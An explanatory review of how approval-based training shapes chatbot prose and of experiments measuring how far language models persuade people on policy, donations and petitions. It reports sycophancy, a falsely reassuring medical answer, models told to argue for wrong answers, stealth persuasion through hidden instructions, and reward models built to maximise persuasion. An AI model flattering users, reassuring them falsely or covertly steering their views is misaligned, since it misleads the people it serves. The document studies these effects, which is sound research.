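# Persuasive language models: how training and evaluation reward rhetoric, and what persuasiveness shows about understanding

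## What do fluency, persuasiveness and rhetorical effect mean for a language model?

A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to answer questions. People ask them about medical, legal and personal problems, and the answers tend to be smooth, confident and often kind in tone. One reason is that developers train and rank the models largely on whether people like the answers, or on scores from other models used in place of human raters.

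That practice raises three questions. What does training on approval select for? How much does the resulting prose persuade its readers? And if it does persuade them, does that show anything about whether the system understands its subject? Answering these questions requires an outline of how a model is built and definitions of a few terms that people tend to use loosely.

### How developers make a model

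*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model takes in a passage from the web and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and uses the error to adjust the model's parameters, the many internal numbers that determine its output. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text. They call this stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model.

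Language models become fluent during pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token. Mahowald and colleagues compared how successive generations of models continued the words "The meaning of life is". A network from the mid-2010s continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and then got worse. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, produced grammatical sentences that made partial sense. GPT-4 produced a passage that a person might have written. No one had rated GPT-2's prose for quality, but it learned some grammar and coherence because predicting the next token well requires them. Pretraining rewards truth less directly, to the extent that the text on the web is true.

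A base model does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation starts with George W. Bush, then moves to the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant varieties and finally the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, replies to the same words with two sentences about Bush and his terms of office.

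Post-training teaches a language model to respond to questions with answers. OpenAI set the pattern for it in 2022 with InstructGPT. Developers first collect questions with good answers, about 10,000 for InstructGPT, and continue the next-token training on these alone, so the model learns to imitate the question-and-answer format. Before this step, Lambert notes, a base model might follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany.

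A labeller then sees a question with two or more answers from the model and marks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though hardly anyone can write down what makes an answer good.

Labellers cannot read every answer that training will generate, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in their place. It takes a question and an answer and outputs one number. Developers adjust it until the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the standard formula, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person would prefer one to the other.

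In the last stage, the assistant generates answers to a large set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers can also use the scores without further training. In best-of-N, the system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score.

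Moving from imitation to scoring matters for style because imitation works on one token at a time, whereas the reward applies to the whole answer. If labellers respond to an answer's tone, length or layout, these affect the score along with its facts. Lambert describes this part of training as largely about style, and credits RLHF with the warm and engaging manner that users now expect. He also argues that post-training affects more than style, since reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a base model's results on a wide range of reasoning tests.

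Training recipes have grown a good deal since InstructGPT. To train Tülu 3 in 2024, researchers used about a million example answers and a million preference pairs, then added a round of training on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. Developers have since greatly expanded this last kind of training, especially for mathematics and code, where a pleasant manner isn't rewarded. No such program can check advice to a worried parent, and approval still counts there. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the responses among the things the company's reward signals take into account.

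Developers also shape some of a model's manner deliberately. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith hope for a character with warmth, "directness and confidence in sharing its perspectives", and a deep commitment to honesty.

### One question, two answers

A parent asked on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions, when to worry about a three-month-old's cough. The baby was sometimes congested but was feeding well and had no fever. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reprints the question with a doctor's reply. Two invented answers to the question will serve as an example.

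The plain answer is "This is probably a cold if he is feeding and behaving as usual, but it could be something else, like RSV. If he feeds less, or still struggles to breathe after you clear his nose, he should see a doctor soon."

The warm answer reads, "You are doing everything right, and of course you're worried. A baby who eats well and has no fever has an ordinary cold and nothing more. Keep going with the saline, and rest easy."

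The HealthTap doctor gave similar advice to the plain answer. A baby who feeds vigorously is likely fine, trouble with feeding or breathing calls for an evaluation soon, and the cause could be RSV, a respiratory virus that can be dangerous in infants. The phrase "nothing more" in the warm answer is therefore wrong, and the answer omits the signs that the parent asked about. A tired parent may well prefer it anyway.

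### Fluent, convincing, persuasive, true

Fluency is how grammatical, coherent and easy to read a text is, whether or not it is true. Both answers are fluent. Perceived persuasiveness is how convincing readers say a text is. A researcher can measure it by asking parents to rate how convincing each answer is from 1 to 7.

Persuasiveness is the change in belief, attitude or behaviour that a text causes, which ratings cannot measure. The researcher would have to randomly assign parents to read either one of the answers or, as a control, an unrelated text, and then ask them how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the baby needs a doctor. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average estimates, in percentage points. A survey of parents cannot establish whether the answer is true, because that depends on the baby's condition.

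Any of these properties can occur without the others. "Infant coughs follow the tides, so worry at high water" is faultless English, but it is false and would neither impress nor persuade a parent. The advice in the plain answer would still be true in a note so garbled that the parent threw it away. Doctors do sometimes write badly. One HealthTap physician, explaining how to tape a football player's fingers, warned that "you can gt a tight ring that tightens as you move". Shekar and colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood such replies and some from a language model, on a scale of 1 to 5. The doctors' replies averaged 4.32. The model's averaged 4.53 when physicians had judged them accurate and 4.56 when physicians had judged them inaccurate, so ease of reading was no guide to accuracy.

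Readers can also rate a text as convincing without changing their minds. A parent who was already sure that the cough was a cold might give the warm answer top marks and still believe what he did before. He might do the same if the answer were misspelt but came from a friend who is a nurse. A text also doesn't have to be true to get high marks. In a second experiment by Shekar and colleagues, with 96 participants, the model's inaccurate replies scored about as well as the doctors' replies for validity and trustworthiness. Physicians put 44% of the model's answers in the low-accuracy group. That figure reflects an early model, but the finding about readers does not depend on how often a model errs.

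Conversely, a text that readers rate poorly may still change their minds. A bare "its RSV go now" is ungrammatical, is probably false of this baby, and might strike the parent as crude, but it could still get the family to go to hospital. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) observed something close to this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to argue for answers that the researchers had assigned. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, and the students learned after each one that it had been wrong. In the exit survey, this group gave the model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and a lower persuasiveness rating than another group gave a model that was always accurate. Yet in the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 61% of them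 to accept its answer. The researchers had no control group here, but estimated the rate expected by chance at about 40%.

In that experiment, whether the model's final answer was true made little difference to whether students adopted it. Across all groups, they adopted it 82% of the time when it was false and 76% when it was true, a gap well within chance. Both rates were high partly because the last question was always one the student had felt unsure about.

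Researchers on health campaigns have argued for years about how well ratings of a message predict its effects. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* (Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues, 2023) cites two reviews that seem to conflict. One found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived and actual effectiveness. The other found that the two measures agreed only 58% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. Both can be right, because the people who rate a message highly may well be the ones it influences, but the better-rated of two messages does not necessarily influence more people.

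In RLHF, a labeller who picks between two answers is rating them. The choice is direct evidence of what people like but rather weak evidence of what would change their minds. Much of the literature on language models' persuasiveness also concerns how people perceive it, according to *I understand your perspective* (2026).

### Persuasion and rhetoric

Psychologists and political scientists usually treat intention as part of persuasion. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) does the same, defining persuasion as communication that intentionally aims to change beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. This definition is hard to apply to language models because people disagree about whether a model intends anything. Defining persuasion by its effect avoids that problem and also covers cases where no one set out to persuade. The parent with the coughing baby wanted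 information, for example, but the warm answer may still change what he does. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) audits such cases in everyday conversations with models, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at models explicitly instructed to persuade.

Rhetoric is the study of how speech persuades. Plato's *Gorgias* contains the argument that it is no art at all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* recalls. Aristotle came to treat it as one, a skill with rules that people can learn, in the account of SaskOER's *Aristotle and the Modes of Appeal*. He distinguished three means of persuasion:

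- Ethos is the character that the speaker displays, which Reed College's *Aristotle & Persuasion* breaks down into wisdom, virtue and goodwill.
- Pathos is the feeling that the speech stirs in its hearers, who judge differently when they are "pleased and friendly" than when they are hostile, as Aristotle puts it.
- Logos is the argument itself, by which the speaker proves, in Aristotle's words, "a truth or an apparent truth".

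The rhetorical effect of a text is what it does to an audience by these means. The warm answer opens with praise and sympathy, which display goodwill and put the parent at ease. It then gives an argument from appetite and temperature that the illness is an ordinary cold. The argument is poor, but "apparent truth" covers arguments that only seem sound. The plain answer has a rhetorical effect too. To some readers, its "probably" will sound like a careful doctor, and they will trust the answer more because of it.

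### Understanding

Roughly, understanding something means using information about it correctly in new cases. Suppose the parent writes again to say that the baby still has no fever but is taking half his usual milk. A system that uses the medical facts correctly will now advise an examination, while one that only matches soothing prose to anxious parents will send the same comfort as before. A reader could not have distinguished the two systems by the wording of the original answer, however good it was. Philosophers and cognitive scientists dispute whether passing such tests is enough for understanding, and some also require conscious experience or a connection to the world beyond text.

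Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is command of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language to reason and act in the world. The two don't always go together in people. Patients with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language, may still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues therefore call it a fallacy to infer that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking. They found the functional competence of models patchy, but they were assessing models from 2024 and earlier. Later models do far better, though it would still be a fallacy to infer that they think well from their command of language alone.

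A bad answer also doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 argued for wrong answers because the researchers had told it to, though it could answer the questions correctly when prompted to. Students who saw only wrong answers thought the model was about as likely to have made an honest mistake as to have been told to mislead. The warm answer to the parent is ambiguous in the same way. The system may lack the facts about RSV, or it may be able to state them on request but have produced reassurance because reassurance scored higher in training.

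## How persuasive are language models, and how is that measured?

Researchers measure a chatbot's persuasiveness against a control group. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Their method is close to standard in the field.

### The standard experiment

1. Participants state how far they agree with a position, such as a government policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three such questions and used ten UK policy issues.
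2. A program assigns each participant at random to a persuader or to a control group.
3. The participant and the persuader exchange typed messages, typically for six turns and 14 minutes in the policy experiments. The control group also chats with an AI, but about a neutral topic.
4. Participants answer the same questions again.
5. The researchers compare the final attitudes of the two groups.

Suppose the average rises from 40 to 54 in the persuaded group and from 40 to 41 in the control group. The persuasive effect is then 13 percentage points, which is the 14-point rise minus the one point that people moved after merely thinking about the question twice. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a difference at the end comes from the conversation.

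In practice the researchers estimate the effect with a regression:

final attitude = initial attitude + issue + group + number of earlier conversations + persuader + participant

The regression estimates a weight for each term, and the weight on "group" is the persuasive effect. The last two terms account for dependence between conversations, since one debater held many and one participant could return for several.

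Participants who are asked the same question twice may stick to their first answer to look consistent. Many researchers now dismiss this worry, but *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* reports that the evidence for dismissing it comes from only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practised survey-takers. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the risk by asking one question on their topic, feminism, alongside two distracting questions about social media and climate change.

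Average effects can also hide large differences between people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked participants for their belief after every message from the model. About half hardly changed their belief. The rest changed theirs a lot early in the conversation, then partly returned to their original view.

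### Why ratings are a weaker measure

It is much cheaper to ask readers how convincing a text is. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the field, describes a group of studies that measured nothing else. Some invented numbers show how ratings can go together with attitude change from reader to reader, as in the research on health campaigns, and still point to the wrong message:

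| | Ratings by three readers (out of 10) | Attitude change of the same readers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Message A | 8, 6, 4 | 6, 4, 2 |
| Message B | 7, 5, 3 | 7, 5, 3 |

Across the six readers, ratings and attitude change are strongly correlated (0.83), but choosing the message with the higher average rating would still mean choosing the less persuasive one. Message A has the higher average rating (6 against 5), while message B changes attitudes more on average (5 points against 4).

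Debating contests rely on ratings too. In an Oxford-style debate, two sides argue for and against a motion and the audience picks a winner. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 Instruct 405B, the assistant version of the Meta model described earlier, in 100 such debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but equalled them on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality.

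The raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether a human or the model had argued it. The arguments may have persuaded them, but raters may also have picked a side they were already starting to agree with. The model dates from 2024, so its even record against good debaters is a poor guide to current systems.

Studies of how persuasive language models are can be hard to combine because they measure different outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combines seven studies, whose outcomes include attitude change, compliance, support for policies and perceived effectiveness. Averaging these outcomes mixes measures of people's behavior with their opinions of a text.

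### Paid participants and demand effects

Participants in the standard experiment, like people giving ratings, may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Social scientists call this a demand effect. The researchers' aim is easy to guess after a stranger has spent ten minutes arguing for a policy.

Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, tested how much participants change their answers to match what researchers expect. They repeated five survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected. The results did not change, and even offering people money to answer as expected did not consistently change them. A blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), suggests that people may read online surveys too carelessly to act on such hints.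 Careless participants would more often make a persuasive effect look too small than too large, since they would not take in the arguments either. None of these experiments involved a conversation with a language model, where the pressure to agree might be stronger.

Demand effects are less of a problem when a study compares two persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A wish to please should raise agreement with both, so it would not easily explain why one persuaded more.

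The participants received about £12 an hour, which gave them a reason to listen to the chatbot as well as answer questions. They could end the conversation after the second turn, but most stayed for longer. People who encounter a political chatbot outside a study are not paid to listen.

### Models against skilled persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with expert human persuaders, who could win cash bonuses of £1,000. The models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, were instructed to persuade by supplying information. The human experts included debaters who had competed at world championship level and canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. Each debater held about five practice conversations beforehand. The canvassers were paid £140 an hour, had a week to prepare, and had held a median of about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

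| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly selected laypeople | 132 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who won a four-round online persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

AI's leads over humans were large relative to the effects themselves. In the first two experiments, AI moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points compared with the control conversation. In the third, canvassers moved them by 6.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

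The researchers also estimated an effect for each debater, because an average could hide a few who matched the AI. The largest effect was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received coaching, still 4.0 points below the AI average.

The coaching took place between the first and second experiments. A tool let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, look back over their results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. In the first experiment the debaters had trailed the AI by 6.0 points. In the second, after coaching, they trailed by 4.1. (These two figures compare the debaters only with the AI conversations of the same experiment, and so differ from the pooled figure in the table.)

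### Length and speed

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To see how much this advantage in length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages to an average of 51 words.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, and some kept overshooting. The researchers therefore reset the requested length every day, using this formula:

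requested length = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 57 by the halfway point, the formula gives (51 − 28.5) / 0.5, or an average of 45 words for the remaining conversations.

When the AI wrote at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the slowed AI had as many turns as before, so longer conversations do not explain its earlier lead. These models therefore argued about as effectively per message as a well-prepared debater, and their advantage came from how much they could write.

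The researchers think the key factor is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 is associated with about the same gain as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers no longer found a statistically detectable difference between human and AI persuaders.

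The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well (R² = 0.75) than the total number of claims. Participants were poor at noticing errors. Their sense that a persuader had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

The evidence on the number of claims is weaker than the speed test, because the researchers assigned length and speed at random but did not assign the number of claims separately, and there were only 13 groups. Each extra claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a given person finds compelling. Some participants may take many arguments as a sign of a strong case. Fast, long messages may also leave people less time to think of objections. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et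 al., 2025) had linked a model's lead over paid human persuaders to emphatic wording. A confident tone was not the explanation here, however, because the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested used fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

Length also helps explain an older result. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, paired 900 people with either a human or GPT-4 for short written debates with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it wrote less than the humans. Under that limit, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than the average human opponent. The estimated odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 21.9% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, but the confidence interval ran from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher.

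GPT-4 was more persuasive when it also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds of greater agreement were then 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who had no such information. The widely repeated claim that GPT-4 won 64.4% of the time comes from converting those odds, 1.812 to 1, into a probability (1.812/2.812). The figure excludes cases where the two were equally persuasive.

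Access to personal information may not make GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues first reported that GPT-4 persuaded significantly better with it than without it. They withdrew that finding in an *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The correct p-value was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes another experiment, in which GPT-4 messages tailored to up to nine personal attributes did no better on average than a good generic message.

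Participants in the debates, unlike those in later experiments, also had to argue for an assigned side, and in most conditions they ended up slightly more attached to it than before. Someone who has just spent ten minutes making a case is probably harder to persuade than someone chatting with a well-informed stranger, so Salvi and colleagues would have found smaller effects than the later experiments did, even with the same model.

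### From opinions to actions

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion through donations, giving participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

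People who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 percentage points more of the bonus than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 points more. The difference of 14.7 points is about 15 pence per person. It came partly from more people giving and partly from larger gifts.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments that found an effect in the same direction. Models asked UK adults to sign real petitions, with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

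The same experiments are a reason for caution about the rest of the literature. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures (the correlation was 0.05). This may be because attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An experiment that records only attitudes could therefore miss whether a campaign gets its sympathisers to act, which is much of its purpose.

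### How long the effects last

Most of the effect on attitudes fades. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the three policy experiments. Among them, the effect of talking with an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking with a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's advantage over humans was still detectable, at 1.5 points. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor human conversations had any remaining effect on donations.

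More of the effect remains after shorter periods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. This persistence is also evidence against demand effects, since people have little reason to keep pleasing a researcher ten months later.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

All of these experiments start by placing people in a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes while it also tries to influence them. They built a working assistant, powered by DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in three US states. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, the researchers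 randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups.

In the stealth group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It could do this in only a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. A control group used the ordinary assistant. The third group also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end of the eight weeks each member had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

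Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers normally spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also translated the results into support for a hypothetical ballot proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month. The open conversation moved 21% of people to the side the assistant argued for, while the stealth treatment moved 1%, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect.

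That 21 is not directly comparable with the 13.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because the units differ. Velez and colleagues counted people who switched between supporting the proposal and not supporting it, and a small change of opinion can be enough for that. On their attitude scale, which runs from 1 to 5, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points. This is 12% of the scale's length, which is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found on a 0 to 100 scale.

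Stealth persuasion had little effect partly because it seldom happened. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, the assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the stealth group never encountered it. But the effect was also small on people who did encounter the arguments. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who encountered at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who did, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

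The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 words from the AI in the open conversation. This fits the evidence that the amount of argument matters. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. The effect was larger among people whose last opening to discuss basic income came within a day of the survey, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

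A smaller test in the same study is less reassuring. Before the main experiment, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had instructions to present social media favourably. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A subtle slant can therefore change opinions when the user is already discussing the subject. However, Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting.

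People in the stealth group were also somewhat more likely to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues then took 437 messages from real conversations in which the assistant had subtly brought up basic income, and generated a new reply to each with instructions to persuade openly. A reward model scored the original reply higher in 67% of the pairs. Training on approval would therefore tend to discourage lecturing users on a policy they had not asked about more than it would discourage a passing remark.

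Real companies could go further by training a model to persuade, instead of only instructing it to, or by slanting its answers on many subjects at once. But the researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

### Voice, rival messages and campaigns

Nearly all of this evidence comes from typed conversations, but Frantzi and colleagues studied spoken ones. They had 616 people in the UK either talk with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes or, as a control, record their own views. In one group they told the model to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough, in another that it has gone too far, and in a third they assigned it no position. They did not instruct it to persuade. Opinions moved towards the model's assigned position in the first two groups, and further in the first than in the second. In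 the third group, they moved in a feminist direction. The model flattered almost everyone, but flattery was associated with how people experienced the conversation and not with whether they changed their minds.

The experiment had no typed version for comparison, so it shows that spoken persuasion works, but not whether it works better than typed persuasion. Moore and colleagues also found that a model persuaded people through audio, but they tested only 24 people, who could read a transcript as they listened. Speech might well reduce AI's advantage over skilled humans, because a 294-word message takes either of them about two minutes to say at an ordinary pace. People can also persuade in person through rapport and physical presence, which are lost in typed messages.

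Participants in the standard experiment hear from one persuader, and no one argues the other side. In a campaign, opponents respond, perhaps with an AI of their own, and voters also talk to friends and see newspapers and advertisements. Voters may already have heard that chatbots can be used to influence them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection. The human persuaders in the experiments were strangers to the participants, and a message from a trusted friend or doctor might be harder for an AI to beat.

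Researchers have so far measured only small actions, such as giving away part of a £1 bonus or signing a petition. AI may affect votes and large donations differently. Its effect on an election would also depend on what the conversations replaced. If a voter would otherwise have spent those 14 minutes with a canvasser, the relevant figure is how much more persuasive the AI is than the canvasser, which is less than half of the AI's full effect.

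## What makes model text persuasive: facts, feeling or confidence?

A chatbot might change opinions by supplying facts, stirring feelings or sounding sure of itself. In the experiments with debaters, AI lost its lead when it had to write short messages slowly, which suggests that facts matter. But a short message also has less room for sympathy and emphasis. To separate the explanations, researchers have to vary how a model argues as well as how much it writes.

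Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, did this in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in more than 91,000 conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. For each conversation, a program picked one of eight strategies at random and put it in the model's instructions:

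- Information: present a lot of facts and evidence.
- Deep canvassing: draw out the person's views and listen before arguing.
- Storytelling: share personal experiences and build a narrative.
- Norms: show that other people, especially similar ones, hold the view.
- Moral reframing: connect the view to the person's own moral values.
- Debate: combine rhetorical techniques found in UK parliamentary debates.
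- Mega: choose freely among all of the above.
- Basic: just be as persuasive as possible.

The basic instruction moved opinions by 8.34 percentage points compared with the control group, and the information strategy moved them by 10.60, about 27% more. The next-best strategy beat the basic instruction by only 1.37 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing may be less persuasive because a model that uses its first turns to ask questions has fewer left for arguments.

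These results apply to the models' attempts at each strategy, and a skilled person might carry some of them out better. Hackenburg and colleagues' later contest with expert humans gives little sign of that. The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts, though the persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison was not randomized.

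### Counting claims

To test whether facts made the messages persuasive, *Levers* used GPT-4o to pick out every checkable statement in them, 466,769 in all. "Rents rose by 9% last year" would count, but "everyone deserves a home" would not. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the checkable statements in 198 of the messages, and their counts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.87).

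Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more, by 0.30 points per additional claim. The correlation across strategies was 0.77, but with so few strategies, the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The program assigned strategies at random but let the model decide how many claims to make. An instruction to give evidence might also make a model's tone more serious or keep it closer to the point, and either could explain some of the gain.

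The gain per claim probably shrinks as the number of claims grows. Conversations in the *Levers* experiments contained 5.6 claims on average. In the later speed test, the unrestricted AI made about 25 more claims than the restricted one. At 0.30 points per claim, those should have added 7.5 points, but the unrestricted AI led by only 4.2. When Hackenburg and colleagues included both the number of claims and the number of words in one regression, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. Length therefore seems to help mainly by making room for claims.

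*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) also found that models persuaded with relevant facts and evidence, and made little use of sophisticated psychological techniques. The study covered conversations about political candidates in three countries and about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Because the models chose their own strategies, the finding is less direct evidence that facts make model text persuasive than results from randomly assigned strategies.

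### Model size, training and personal data

Larger models were more persuasive in the *Levers* experiments. A tenfold increase in pretraining computation was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. The gain was 1.83 points among open models that the researchers post-trained in the same way, which is the cleanest evidence for an effect of size. The researchers found no reliable effect of size among assistants that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

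Post-training could matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, although the two differed only in post-training. Going by the overall trend, a developer would have to increase pretraining computation more than a hundredfold to gain as much. The newer GPT-4o also beat GPT-4.5, which by outside estimates took over five times as much computation to pretrain. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, but found that the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information strategy and fewer than 10 under the others.

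Personal information made models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave models a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In other versions they added details such as age, education and political party, and used all of this to train the model or choose among its replies. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than one.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. They built a reward model like the one in RLHF, except that it predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion instead of which reply people would prefer. They trained it on 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o. The system then used best-of-N sampling: at each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

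This raised the persuasiveness of two open Llama models by 2.32 points, from 7.3. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Companies' own models gained only 0.63 points, perhaps because their draft replies were more alike and gave the reward model less to choose from. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

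The additional claims explain only part of the reward model's effect. It increased the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The reward model may also have selected better claims, a better tone or arguments that fitted the conversation more closely. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the experimental conditions, and 75% for companies' own models.

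### What persuasion cost in accuracy

Another version of GPT-4o, with access to web search, rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. It gave 81% of claims more than 50, the threshold that the researchers used for accuracy. Its ratings also agreed well with those of the professional fact-checkers (0.84). Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasive effect (percentage points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
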